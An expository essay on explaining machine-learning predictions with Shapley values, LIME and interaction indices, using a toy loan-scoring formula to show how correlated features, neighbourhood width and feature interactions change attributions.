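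Frye and colleagues conclude that the marginal method can hide bias. Sundararajan and Najmi worry about the opposite error, in which a fairness auditor sees credit assigned to a feature the model doesn't use and wrongly concludes that the model is sensitive to it. Whether a program reads sex is a separate question from whether its output varies with sex, and one number per feature can't answer both. The same problem arises with the lender's formula and the stand-in, which matches it on every past applicant but uses C in place of A. The marginal method gives 0.25 to A for the lender's formula and 0.25 to C for the stand-in. The conditional method gives 0.117 to both A and C for either formula, so an auditor can't tell from these values which one the lender runs.

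The marginal answer is better here if the question is how the model computes its output. An auditor who wants to know whether men and women get different scores can compare their average scores without Shapley values.

Simulations by supporters of the marginal and conditional methods can't settle much about which is better, because each side used a benchmark on which its own method was bound to do best. Janzing and colleagues tested linear models and defined the correct attribution as the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average, which is what the marginal method computes for a linear model. Aas and colleagues measured errors against the exact conditional values, which the conditional methods are designed to estimate.

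*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice between the marginal and conditional versions depends on whether one wants attributions that are true to the model or true to the data. The paper works through two applications, which *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) summarises. The marginal version is the natural choice for a loan applicant who wants to know which features directly raise her chances. In research on gene expression in a blood cancer, the conditional version identified more of the genes that mattered.

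A result from Frye and colleagues explains the second case. As a model approaches the true probability of the outcome, its conditional value function approaches the true probability given the known features, which does not depend on the model. They checked this on survey data in which ten yes/no answers about other drugs predicted whether a person had used LSD. They trained a separate forest of decision trees on each of the 1,024 subsets of answers and measured how much accuracy each answer added. The results matched the original model's conditional attributions.

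The conditional version is therefore a reasonable tool for learning about drugs or genes. I would not use it to explain a loan refusal, because the applicant is asking about the lender's program.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* rejects the whole approach.

This 2020 paper argues that the game-theoretic set-up doesn't match how people use it, and advises against Shapley-based explanations outside narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. The lender's model gives this some support, because the conditional version assigns credit to a column the program never reads and the marginal version has a different fault.

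### Scores for applicants who cannot exist

To find the marginal value of knowing only about the missed payment, the calculation fills in credit history from past applicants, half of whom have a long history. The model must therefore score people with a missed payment and a long history (A = 1, C = 0), but the lender has never had such an applicant. With eight coalitions and four kinds of background applicant, the full calculation uses 32 inputs, 8 of which pair A and C in a way that never occurs.

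This is harmless with the lender's formula, which ignores C. But suppose training had added the term −0.3A(1 − C). The term is zero for everyone on file, so no applicant's score or decision changes. The marginal attributions still change, to 0.175 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.075 for C, and high debt replaces the missed payment as the main reason. These numbers are faithful to the new formula, which does contain C. But the training data could not have determined the −0.3, and the applicant has no reason to care how the model would treat combinations of features that no one has.

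Frye and colleagues tested how often this matters on 10,000 artificial data points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all the features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features read the opposite value. A tree-based outlier detector identified every outlier correctly. The researchers counted an explanation as wrong if those five features didn't receive the five largest attributions. Marginal explanations were wrong for a quarter of the outliers with little noise and for two-thirds with the most noise, because filling in absent features from other points mixed 0s with 1s and so created new outliers. Conditional explanations were wrong far less often.

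This is better evidence than the earlier simulations because the answer key doesn't come from either value function. But the key does come from the data, so it records why the point is unusual rather than which features the detector used. A detector could rely heavily on a sixth feature and still get every case right.

### An experiment at the Bank of England

In June 2026, Cickovic and Serafino reported a larger simulation in *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog. They generated two datasets of 50,000 rows and 50 features, one with independent features and one with mostly mild correlations (median absolute value about 0.20). In both, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network. They ranked the features with SHAP, LIME and two methods that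 describe a model as a whole, and compared each ranking with the true weights. They repeated this 500 times.

With independent features, the rankings agreed almost perfectly with the true weights. With correlated features, the median rank agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, where 1 is perfect, and in some runs it was negative. Features from the true top three sometimes ranked below tenth. Cickovic and Serafino conclude that correlation makes these methods unreliable for identifying what drives a model's behaviour.

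The experiment doesn't show this, because the true weights are those of the process that generated the data, not those of the fitted models. When features are correlated, a model can predict well with weights quite different from the true ones. Suppose short credit histories cause defaults and missed payments don't, but the two always coincide in the lender's file. Training could then produce a formula that uses only missed payments. An attribution that gives all the credit to missed payments and none to short credit histories would describe that formula correctly but fail this test.

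The linear regression is easy to check because the weight-times-distance rule gives its marginal SHAP values, even when the features are strongly correlated. If a ranking based on these values differs from the true ranking, the likely reasons are that the fitted weights differ from the true weights or that some features vary more than others. Comparing the rankings with the fitted weights would separate these effects from errors in the explanation.

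The experiment does support a warning against using attributions to learn about the world. A bank that ranks features by SHAP to find out why its customers default could easily be misled, even by mild correlations.

The choice of value function doesn't always change the ranking of features. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (Padi, Morampudi and colleagues, 2026) used boosted trees to predict whether students would answer questions correctly. In its main dataset, 10 of the 78 pairs of features had correlations of at least 0.40. The overall rankings hardly differed across two versions of TreeSHAP, different random seeds and different splits of the data, with rank correlations from 0.989 to 1. But these rankings average over many students, and attributions for individual students can differ even when the averages agree. The comparison also lacks a properly conditional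 method. TreeSHAP's version based on training proportions is not one, and it stayed close to the marginal results in Frye and colleagues' drug data.

### Remedies for correlated features

Conditional values are hard to estimate because, with 28 continuous features, no past customer matches a new one exactly. Aas and colleagues tested several estimation methods on simulated data with ten skewed features, for which they could compute the correct conditional values.

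| Method | How it fills in absent features | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | from the background data, ignoring the known features | 1.182 |
| TreeSHAP | from training proportions in the trees | 1.181 |
| Gaussian copula | from each feature's own distribution, with bell-curve dependence | 0.526 |
| Gaussian | from a joint bell curve fitted to the data | 0.377 |
| Empirical | from past cases, weighted by similarity in the known features | 0.307 |
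| Combined | empirical for up to three known features, Gaussian for more | 0.199 |

They then applied the combined method to a model of mortgage default with 28 features taken from customers' bank transactions. For one customer, the group of features that raised the predicted risk most under the combined method lowered it most under KernelSHAP. Nobody knows the exact conditional values for this model, but a loan officer would have drawn opposite conclusions about those features from the two methods.

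Frye and colleagues instead train a second neural network to predict the model's score from an incomplete case, in which a special value marks the absent features. The network that minimises the squared error is the conditional value function. On the drug data, the trained network's error was 0.0441, compared with 0.0634 for marginal filling and 0.0436 for the best possible estimate. The network has to be retrained for every new model. The original objection also still applies, because even a perfect conditional method assigns 0.117 to the lender's unused column.

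Another remedy keeps the marginal approach but discards unrealistic inputs. ManifoldShap (Taufiq et al., 2023) estimates which region of the input space contains realistic cases and fills in absent features only within it. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, August 2026) replaces the estimate with rules about which features determine others. It finds these rules using the database's structure, the query that built the table and the data themselves. For example, age determines life stage, so nobody can be 35 and "older", and RelShap removes combinations that break this rule. The rules also save time, because age alone gives the same information as age and life stage together, so the program can compute the result once and reuse it.

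In Lee and colleagues' loan example, KernelSHAP gives life stage an attribution of 0.2299, making it the main reason for refusing a 35-year-old. RelShap gives life stage zero and ranks age first. Lee and colleagues call the KernelSHAP figure an artefact of impossible combinations of feature values. But they computed it exactly, and an exact marginal attribution is nonzero only if the model uses the feature. The classifier must therefore use life stage somewhere, which RelShap's zero hides. They also report controlled tests in which RelShap found the dominant feature while KernelSHAP, conditional SHAP and ManifoldShap did not. They describe the benefit as faithfulness to the process that generated the data, the standard Cickovic and Serafino used.

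Neither restriction would help the lender. If only applicants with A equal to C are permitted, then knowing C fixes A, and the attributions return to 0.117, 0.217 and 0.117. Any method that scores only realistic applicants cannot distinguish the lender's formula from the stand-in, because the two differ only on applicants who cannot exist.

Causal Shapley values, which Heskes and colleagues introduced in 2020, assign credit according to a diagram of which features affect which. If missed payments led to short recorded histories, setting C would not change A, and C would get zero. If short histories led people to miss payments, setting C would change A, and C would again get 0.117, all of it indirect because C affects the score only through A. A lender rarely knows which diagram is right, and can't tell from the file when the two features always coincide. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues left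 both causal and realistic-input variants out of their fraud study because these need assumptions or generative models that often don't suit systems that must respond within milliseconds.

The simplest remedy is to give attributions to groups of correlated features. Aas and colleagues sorted the 28 mortgage features into 12 groups by rank correlation and added up the Shapley values within each. For the lender, the values for A and C sum to 0.25 with the marginal method and 0.233 with the conditional one. Treating the pair as a single player from the start works better. The pair is independent of debt, so both methods then give the pair 0.25 and debt 0.20.

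In real data the groups will still be somewhat correlated with each other, so some disagreement will remain. Cickovic and Serafino also recommend grouping, but warn that with many correlated variables, defining sensible groups can become a research project in itself. And grouping hides which variables in a group the model uses. A value of 0.25 for "payment record and credit history" may be enough for the applicant, but not for an auditor who has to check that the model ignores credit history.

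## Local surrogate models

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs only the model's outputs, and it relies on the idea that a complicated function is often nearly linear near any one case. Like KernelSHAP, it fits a weighted sum of yes/no features to the model's outputs on altered copies of a case, but it gives the most weight to the copies that most resemble the case.

To explain why a classifier flagged a message as fraud, LIME goes through five steps:

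1. It lists the distinct words in the message. Each word becomes a yes/no feature ("this word is present"), even if the classifier works on something less readable.
2. It makes copies with words missing. For each copy it picks at random how many words to delete, then which ones.
3. It runs the classifier on each copy and records the probability of fraud.
4. It gives each copy a weight that falls as more words go missing.
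5. It fits a linear model with at most K words to the recorded probabilities. The coefficients are the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the objective as choosing the simple model g that minimises

sum over copies z of π(z) [ f(z) − g(z′) ]² + Ω(g)

where f is the classifier, z′ is the row of ones and zeros showing which words copy z kept, π(z) is the copy's weight and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. They set the penalty to zero for models with up to K words and to infinity for larger ones. Finding the best K words exactly is too slow, so they select K with the lasso, a regression that sets small coefficients to zero, and then refit by least squares.

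Tabular data needs a different procedure because a value such as a customer's income can't be deleted. According to *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), the public software by default cuts each numerical feature into four bins with equal numbers of training cases. For each copy and each feature, it picks a bin at random, then draws a value from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges. Each yes/no feature records whether the copy's value is in the same bin as the customer's, so the explanation refers to ranges, such as an income between 20,000 and 30,000. The software picks the bins for different features independently, so it produces unrealistic combinations of values, as marginal SHAP does.

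A copy that differs from the case in k bins gets the weight exp(−k/(2ν²)), where ν is the width of the neighbourhood. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default width as √(0.75d) for d features. At this width, a copy that differs in every feature has about half the weight of one that matches in all of them, so the neighbourhood is hardly local. The default for text is similar, and a message with half its words missing has about half the weight of the full message.

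In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's faithfulness on reviews of books and DVDs. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME's ten-word explanations recovered more than 90% of these words on average. A method that removed one word at a time did much worse on the trees, where removing a single word often doesn't change the prediction. In a second test, they marked a quarter of the words as untrustworthy and asked whether each prediction would change without them. LIME's linear model predicted this better than three alternatives for all four classifiers reported. The first test checked only which words LIME listed, not whether their coefficients were right.

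### How the width decides the answer

In the credit model, LIME can mask a feature by setting it to 0. C has no effect, so four inputs are enough: the refused applicant (0.8), the same applicant without the missed payment (0.2), without the high debt (0.3) and without either (0.1). A weighted sum with a constant and two slopes can't match all four scores because the missed payment and high debt interact.

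| | Equal weights | Weights 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 | Neighbourhood shrinking to nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope for A (missed payment) | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Slope for B (high debt) | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Surrogate's score for the applicant (true score 0.80) | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Surrogate's score with neither problem (true score 0.10) | 0.00 | −0.17 | −0.30 |
| Share of variation reproduced, using the same weights (R²) | 0.86 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

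In the middle column, the applicant has weight 1, each input with one change has 0.5, and the input with both changes has 0.1.

With equal weights, the slope for a missed payment is the average of its effect with high debt, 0.60, and without it, 0.20, which is 0.40. As the weights concentrate on the applicant, the slope approaches 0.60, the effect of removing the missed payment and changing nothing else. Both slopes are calculated correctly, but they measure different effects. For high debt, the equal-weights slope is 0.30, while the true effect of clearing the applicant's debt is 0.50. Taking the slope for that effect would mislead her, as would taking the Shapley value of 0.20 for it.

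The same sensitivity appears in real credit data. *Regional Explanations* (2026) explained a random forest trained on the German credit dataset (1,000 applicants, 20 features) using two slightly different widths, and 20% of the coefficients changed sign. A reader would take a feature whose coefficient changed sign as a reason for refusal at one width and for approval at the other.

Local fidelity doesn't determine which width to use. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) compared several ways of drawing the copies and found that the choice changed coefficients and rankings without comparable changes in fidelity on held-out copies. Some surrogates also produced probabilities below 0 or above 1, like the negative scores in the table. In the credit model, R² is high at every width and always highest for the narrowest neighbourhood, although that neighbourhood's surrogate is off by 0.4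 for an applicant with neither problem.

### What the coefficients converge to

With enough copies, LIME's coefficients settle on fixed values, and Garreau and von Luxburg derived a formula for them. For very wide neighbourhoods it reduces to

coefficient of feature j = p/(p − 1) × [ average output when j is in the customer's bin − average output overall ]

where p is the number of bins and the averages run over the random copies. The credit features have two bins each. The average score is 0.55 with a missed payment and 0.35 overall, so the coefficient is 2 × 0.20 = 0.40, as in the table. At other widths the full formula gives (0.6 + 0.2w)/(1 + w) for the missed payment, where w is the weight of a copy with one change. At the default width for three features, w is 0.80 and the slope is 0.42, close to the equal-weights answer.

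The formula correctly gives a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise, to any feature that the model ignores. The explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations, which helps with forests and boosted trees. If the model is linear, each coefficient is the model's weight for the feature times the average distance between the middle of the customer's bin and the middles of the other bins, counting distances to bins above the customer's as negative.

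The scale factor causes trouble because it depends on the bins. Take a feature spread evenly between −10 and 10. With four bins, the midpoints are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. A customer at 0.1 is in the third bin, where the factor is 3.33, while a customer at −0.1 is in the second, where it is −3.33, so two nearly identical customers get opposite explanations of the same linear model. With five bins, both customers are in the middle one, the factor is zero, and the feature disappears from the explanation however large its weight in the model. Garreau and von Luxburg produced this effect with a ten-feature linear model, where going from four bins to five eliminated every coefficient in the explanation.

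Because of binning, LIME also gives the same explanation, again apart from sampling noise, to any two customers who share a bin on every feature. If the model's threshold separates two such customers, the lender accepts one and refuses the other, and LIME can't show why.

Interactions between features cause a different error. Suppose a fraud model outputs 1 for payments that are in the top quarter by size and made in the last quarter of the day, and 0 for all others. A payment at noon scores 0 whatever its size. At the default width, LIME still gives size a coefficient of 0.23 for a large payment at noon, because many of the perturbed copies fall in the last quarter of the day, when size does affect the score. Garreau and von Luxburg call such results artefacts and expect them to be less visible with many features, since a case then rarely lines up with a distant region of high scores.

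In a simplified version of LIME, the choice of width alone can reduce a feature's coefficient to zero. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyzes this version, which measures closeness by the actual distance between inputs instead of by counting bins. For the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, in which the two features matter equally, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1 with a width of 1, but the second was zero with a width of 0.53. The default software's coefficients don't depend on the width for linear models, but for a non-linear model of wine quality they changed sign as the width varied.

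For the text version of LIME, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) shows that when the classifier is linear, a word's coefficient is roughly 1.36 times the classifier's weight for the word times the word's frequency score in the message. For small decision trees, the words in the rules get large coefficients and the other words get small but nonzero ones. Suppose a three-word message follows the credit formula, with A, B and C standing for the presence of its three words. With equal weights, Mardaoui and Garreau's formula gives coefficients of 0.33, 0.23 and −0.07, so the unused word, C, appears to count slightly against the prediction. This happens because LIME chooses how many words to delete before choosing which, so the deletions are not independent and part of the interaction is attributed to C. The effect shrinks as texts get longer. The width can also change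 a coefficient's sign. In one of their examples, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a width of 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2, with the default at 0.25.

### Very narrow neighbourhoods

Setting a tiny neighbourhood width to find the effect of changing one feature alone fails in practice. In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) explained a random forest trained on wine data and, at a width of 0.1, got coefficients of exactly zero for every feature. Nearly all the weight had fallen on the case itself, so the regression had nothing to compare it with.

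Garreau and von Luxburg also state that the coefficients vanish as the width goes to zero. This happens with the default software, which adds a small penalty on large coefficients, but not with exact least squares, where the credit slopes go to 0.60 and 0.50. At a width of 0.1, changing one bin multiplies a copy's weight by exp(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻²². The penalty then far outweighs the data and pushes the coefficients to practically zero.

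Gaudel and colleagues' fix, s-LIME, draws its copies at distances that shrink with the width and weights them all equally, so their weights never become negligible. For a smooth model, the coefficients approach the model's gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each feature, as the width shrinks. Gaudel and colleagues compared LIME and s-LIME, each at its best width. In the table below, recall is the share of the model's true features that the explanation included.

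| Model explained | Measure | s-LIME | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, COMPAS reoffending data | recall | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Neural network, COMPAS | R² | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Neural network, diabetes data | R² | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Decision tree, COMPAS | recall | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Random forest, COMPAS | R² | 0.30 | 0.30 |

s-LIME improves substantially on smooth models but not on trees. A tree's output is flat almost everywhere and jumps at its splits, so its gradient is usually zero and uninformative. This seriously limits s-LIME in lending, where tree ensembles are common. It also can't handle text, because a word is either present or absent.

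### Variation between runs

LIME draws its copies at random, so two runs on the same customer can differ. With equal weights and 5,000 copies, the slope for a missed payment has a standard error of about 0.003, far less than the 0.20 that the choice of width can add. With 100 copies, the standard error is 0.02. This noise comes entirely from the interaction. If the lender's formula were a plain sum, any sample varied enough to fit the slopes would give them exactly. Models with stronger interactions therefore need more copies, and features with similar coefficients will swap ranks between runs most often.

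The proven guarantees are far too conservative to help a user choose how many copies to draw. Mardaoui and Garreau's bound for text includes the factor exp(10/ν²), which is about 10⁶⁹ at the default width. In their experiments, 5,000 copies were enough for the coefficients to match the theory well.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, measured how often LIME picked the same features across repeated runs. They built artificial data with eight features, using a decision tree to sort the cases into six groups, each with its own rule based on three features. They trained a random forest on the data, ran LIME 100 times on one case from each group and recorded its top three features. The selection varied between runs. In three groups, LIME mostly chose the features that sorted cases into groups, rather than those in the group's own rule. When they sampled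 perturbed copies of one of these cases from a region a tenth as wide, LIME picked the features in the group's own rule.

The second result comes from the width rather than from randomness, so more runs would not have changed it. It is not clearly an error, because the features that sort people into groups do affect the score of anyone who could move to another group.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, a commercial system that rates defendants' risk of reoffending. LIME chose the same five features, including race and age, in nearly every run and for both defendants tested. Zhang and colleagues called the explanations trustworthy because they were consistent, but consistency only shows that LIME had drawn enough copies. The equal-weights slopes of the credit model would be the same in every long enough run, yet the surrogate with those slopes gets all four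 scores wrong by 0.1. The explanations also describe the random forest, and COMPAS itself may work differently. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reported in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* that about 42.5% of 181 business research papers using SHAP or LIME made a related unsupported inference, treating the explanations as evidence about the world the data came from.

How much LIME's explanations vary between runs depends on the task. In *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), LIME gave very consistent explanations of fault detection in energy systems, but less consistent ones for a neural network that predicted energy use, especially for cases near the boundary between building types.

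### LIME, KernelSHAP and gradients as one method

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight common attribution methods all fit a linear model to the complex one. They differ in which inputs they fit it to and in how they measure the error. Some of these methods use gradients, which the credit formula has if it accepts fractions between 0 and 1. With an applicant who has neither problem as the baseline, five of the methods give:

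| Method | Inputs it uses | Missed payment | High debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME with equal weights | every combination of masked features | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| KernelSHAP | every combination, with Shapley weights | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Integrated gradients | points on a straight line from the baseline to the applicant | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Occlusion | one masked feature at a time | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Gradient times input | the applicant's immediate surroundings | 0.60 | 0.50 |

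LIME and KernelSHAP agree here only because no interaction involves more than two features.

Han and colleagues prove that however well a surrogate fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its worst error is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error that any surrogate of its type could achieve over all inputs. They call this a no-free-lunch theorem. For weighted sums and the credit model, this minimum is 0.1. The equal-weights surrogate has an error of 0.1 on each of the four inputs, while the narrowest surrogate is exact on three and has an error of 0.4 on the last. The theorem doesn't determine which surrogate is better, so someone has to decide which inputs matter for the question at hand. An applicant who wants to know what she could change needs a surrogate that is accurate for inputs one change away from her own, which favours the narrowest one.

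The theorem does not apply when the complex model is itself linear, because one surrogate can then match it everywhere. Han and colleagues propose as a sanity check that a method should recover the model when the model is linear. With yes/no inputs, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion pass. With continuous inputs, they return each weight multiplied by the feature's value, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, return the weights themselves. Han and colleagues therefore recommend the gradient methods for continuous data. This preference seems too strong, because both kinds of output describe the model correctly. The weight on income, for example, measures how fast the score changes with income, while the weight times the value measures how much a customer's income contributes to the score compared with an income of zero.

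Masking has a more serious weakness with continuous inputs because it tests only two values of each feature. If the model's output varies between those values but is the same at both, masking detects no effect. Han and colleagues give a sine wave as the example, but the same problem would arise with a risk score that is high for middling account ages and equally low for new and old accounts.

They also ran experiments on two datasets, one of which contained 9,871 applications for home-equity credit. They changed the features that each method had ranked as least important and measured how far the prediction moved. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP and the other methods that work by masking or scaling did best. When they added random noise instead, plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best. This kind of test favors methods fitted to similar inputs, so a user should also choose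 the test to suit the question.

### Repairs to LIME

*Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey, lists dozens of variants, many of which aim to make runs agree. One of them, also named S-LIME, keeps drawing copies until a statistical test shows that the next feature to enter the explanation is settled. BayLIME starts every run from the same prior beliefs about the coefficients and updates them with the copies. This makes short runs agree better, but if the prior is wrong, they can agree on a wrong explanation. Gaudel and colleagues describe DLIME, which replaces random copies with real training cases from the same cluster as the customer, and OptiLIME, which searches for a width that balances fit against stability. They note that larger widths tend to be more stable. For the credit model, a larger width pulls the answer towards 0.40 and away from the effect of a single change.

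Other variants fit the local model to better inputs. MAPLE, which Sarpong and Commey describe, uses real training cases instead of invented customers, weighting them by how a tree ensemble groups them with the case being explained. *ABLE* (2025) builds its local model from adversarial pairs, which are nearly identical inputs that the classifier treats differently. These pairs lie close to the decision boundary, the region that matters when an applicant asks what would change the decision.

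None of this removes the limits of a linear surrogate. *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) illustrates them with an image classifier that gave a photo an 83% probability of showing an Eskimo dog. LIME's two most important patches had coefficients of 0.4 and 0.3. With only the top patch visible, the probability was 77%. Adding the second raised it to 81%, a gain of 4 points rather than the 30 its coefficient suggests. The patches were largely redundant, which no pair of coefficients can express.

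LIMEtree therefore fits a small regression tree in place of the weighted sum. Under certain conditions, the tree reproduces the model's outputs on the masked copies exactly. For the credit model, a tree with four leaves does so, and the applicant can read from it that her score would be 0.2 without the missed payment. But if every combination of 10 features gets a different score, an exact tree needs 1,024 leaves. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) similarly uses trees, trained like neural networks, and evaluates surrogates on their fidelity, on whether repeated runs agree, and on whether similar inputs get similar explanations.

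*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) introduces HF-LIME, which draws its copies from a ball around the case and fits a sum of bent lines and their products. It reproduced the model with significantly lower error than LIME on every dataset and classifier tested, and its error varied less from case to case. Much of that gain should be expected, because a more flexible curve can follow the model more closely. The reader also has to interpret bends and products instead of one number per feature. Anyone who condenses these into a bar chart must again decide how to divide the 0.4 that a missed payment and high debt add only when they occur together.

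## Additive models and interactions between features

If the lender's formula had no joint term, Shapley values would describe it perfectly. The same is true of a much larger class of models, the generalized additive models (GAMs), which add up one function per feature:

f(x) = c + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_d(x_d)

Each function can have any shape. For example, risk could be flat for card use up to 80% of the limit and rise steeply above it, as long as the effect of card use never depends on another feature.

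To find the marginal Shapley value of feature j, take any coalition S without it. Each known feature contributes its own term to v(S), and each absent feature contributes the average of its term over past applicants. When j joins, its own term replaces its average and nothing else changes:

v(S with j) − v(S) = gⱼ(xⱼ) − average of gⱼ

The right-hand side does not depend on S, so feature j adds the same amount in every order, and that amount is its Shapley value. This holds even when the features are correlated, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. The weight-times-distance rule for linear models is a special case.

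Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove a general version of this. They also trained a GAM on US census data and ran ordinary KernelSHAP on the model. For the feature they plotted, the attributions lay almost exactly on the model's curve. An auditor who plots many customers' attributions for a feature against its value would recover that feature's curve, shifted by a constant. A single customer's attributions give only one point on each curve, so they don't show a customer just below the 80% mark that the curve rises steeply above it. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) study this kind of limit in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*

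With the conditional value function, the result holds only if the features are independent. Otherwise, learning one feature's value changes the expected values of the other features' terms, so the amount j adds again depends on S.

### Where the joint effect goes

The marginal value function splits the refused applicant's score into four parts:

| Part | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | v(none) | 0.35 |
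| Missed payment alone | 0.55 − 0.35 | 0.20 |
| High debt alone | 0.50 − 0.35 | 0.15 |
| The two jointly | 0.80 − 0.55 − 0.50 + 0.35 | 0.10 |

The joint part is 0.10, although the formula's interaction term is 0.4. Half of the background applicants have high debt, so the average score of people with a missed payment already includes some of the interaction, and that share is counted in the separate parts. If the baseline were the problem-free applicant, the four parts would be the formula's coefficients: 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4.

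Shapley values divide every joint part equally among the features involved:

φᵢ = sum over all groups S containing i of (joint part of S) / |S|

The missed payment therefore gets 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25, and high debt gets 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20. *InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) recommends this formula to newcomers as more intuitive than the usual one.

A reader can't tell from the two attributions that part of each comes from the interaction. If the lender had used −0.1 + 0.5A + 0.4B, which has no interaction, the applicant's score, the average and her attributions would be the same, and so would the decisions for all four kinds of applicant. But without the high debt, she would score 0.40 under this additive model and 0.30 under the real one.

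An attribution of zero can be just as misleading, because it does not show that the model ignores the feature. If the missed payment's separate part were −0.05, half of the joint part would cancel it and its attribution would be zero. Removing the missed payment would still lower her score by 0.05.

In the extreme case, features affect the score only through their interaction. Suppose a fraud model outputs 1 if either the card or the delivery address is foreign, but not both, and 0 otherwise. Each is foreign in half of past payments, independently of the other. For a foreign card and a domestic address, the score is 1, but knowing either fact alone leaves the expected score at 0.5. Both separate parts are therefore zero, and the joint part of 0.5 is split equally, so each feature gets 0.25. When a foreign card is used with a foreign address, the score is 0 and the card gets −0.25. An analyst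 who saw only the first payment would naturally but wrongly conclude that the model treats foreign cards as suspicious in general.

In a GAM, everyone with the same value of a feature gets the same attribution for it. In the credit model, by contrast, a missed payment gets 0.25 for an applicant with high debt and 0.15 for one with low debt. An auditor who plots the attributions for many applicants will see this scatter and can infer an interaction, but an applicant sees only her own list.

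### Attributions that report interactions

The obvious repair is to give joint effects numbers of their own. The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens introduced in 1999, does this for a pair i and j by averaging

v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

over all coalitions S without them. According to *TN-SHAP-G* (2026), the weight of a coalition is |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!, where n is the number of features. For the lender, S can be empty or contain only C. Both give 0.10, so the index for missed payment and high debt is 0.10.

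Adding this 0.10 to the ordinary Shapley values of 0.25 and 0.20 counts the joint effect twice, giving a total of 0.55 when only 0.45 needs explaining. Bordt and von Luxburg's n-Shapley values correct for this. At order 2, they subtract half of each pair's index from each of its two features, which leaves 0.20 and 0.15 for the features and 0.10 for the pair. Software for tree models can compute this version exactly, under the name "SHAP interaction values". Higher orders add values for triples, quadruples and so on, until every joint part has its own value.

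Two other indices treat interactions above the chosen order differently. The Shapley–Taylor index assigns them all to the largest groups it reports, so they don't affect the lower-order terms. Faith-Shap repeats KernelSHAP's weighted regression with extra columns for pairs or larger groups, so its values are the best fit of the chosen order. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that with the marginal value function, all three indices give the same values and recover the model exactly if it has no interactions above that order.

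If it does have them, the three can disagree. Suppose the lender adds 0.6 to the score only when all three problems occur together, and a problem-free applicant is the baseline. For someone with all three:

| Method | Each feature | Each pair | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.20 | not reported | not reported |
| n-Shapley values, order 2 | −0.10 | 0.30 | not reported |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | −0.10 | 0.30 | not reported |
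| Shapley–Taylor, order 2 | 0 | 0.20 | not reported |
| Any of the three indices, order 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |

Every row adds up to 0.6, but two of the methods give a missed payment a negative attribution even though it can never lower anyone's score in this model. Leaving out only the highest order of interaction can therefore produce a stranger explanation than leaving out interactions altogether.

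The sign of an interaction is also hard to interpret. *TN-SHAP-G* equates a positive index with synergy and a negative one with redundancy, but *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) argues that a negative index can mean either that two features substitute for each other or that one switches the other off. One fraud model might treat a new device and a new address as interchangeable warnings, so that the second adds little. Another might let a confirmed phone call cancel the warning from the new device. The joint part could be negative in both models, so a reader would also need the separate parts to tell them apart.

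With the conditional value function, a negative interaction may come from redundancy in the data rather than from the model. A missed payment and a short history each raise the lender's expected score by 0.20, and knowing both also raises it by 0.20, so their interaction is −0.20 even though the formula has no term that combines them. Enouen and Liu distinguish this redundancy from synergy and show that Shapley values mix the two.

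### How many orders a model needs

The number of possible terms grows quickly with the order:

| Features | Single | Pairs | Triples | Groups of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 120 | 252 |
| 20 | 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 15,504 |
| 100 | 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | about 75 million |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 499,500 | about 166 million | about 8 trillion |

Enouen and Liu propose a simple check on whether single-feature attributions are enough, which is to train a GAM on the same task. If it matches the complex model, SHAP can generally be trusted there. They prove that SHAP, with the conditional value function, can settle every question about a class of models only if the class has no interactions, and that Faith-Shap of order k can do so only if there are none above order k. They then compared neural networks with additive models on three tasks:

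| Task | Neural network | Additive, no interactions | Additive, with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly demand for shared bikes (error) | 6.59% | 17.4% | 6.23% |
| Tree species on a plot of land (accuracy) | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
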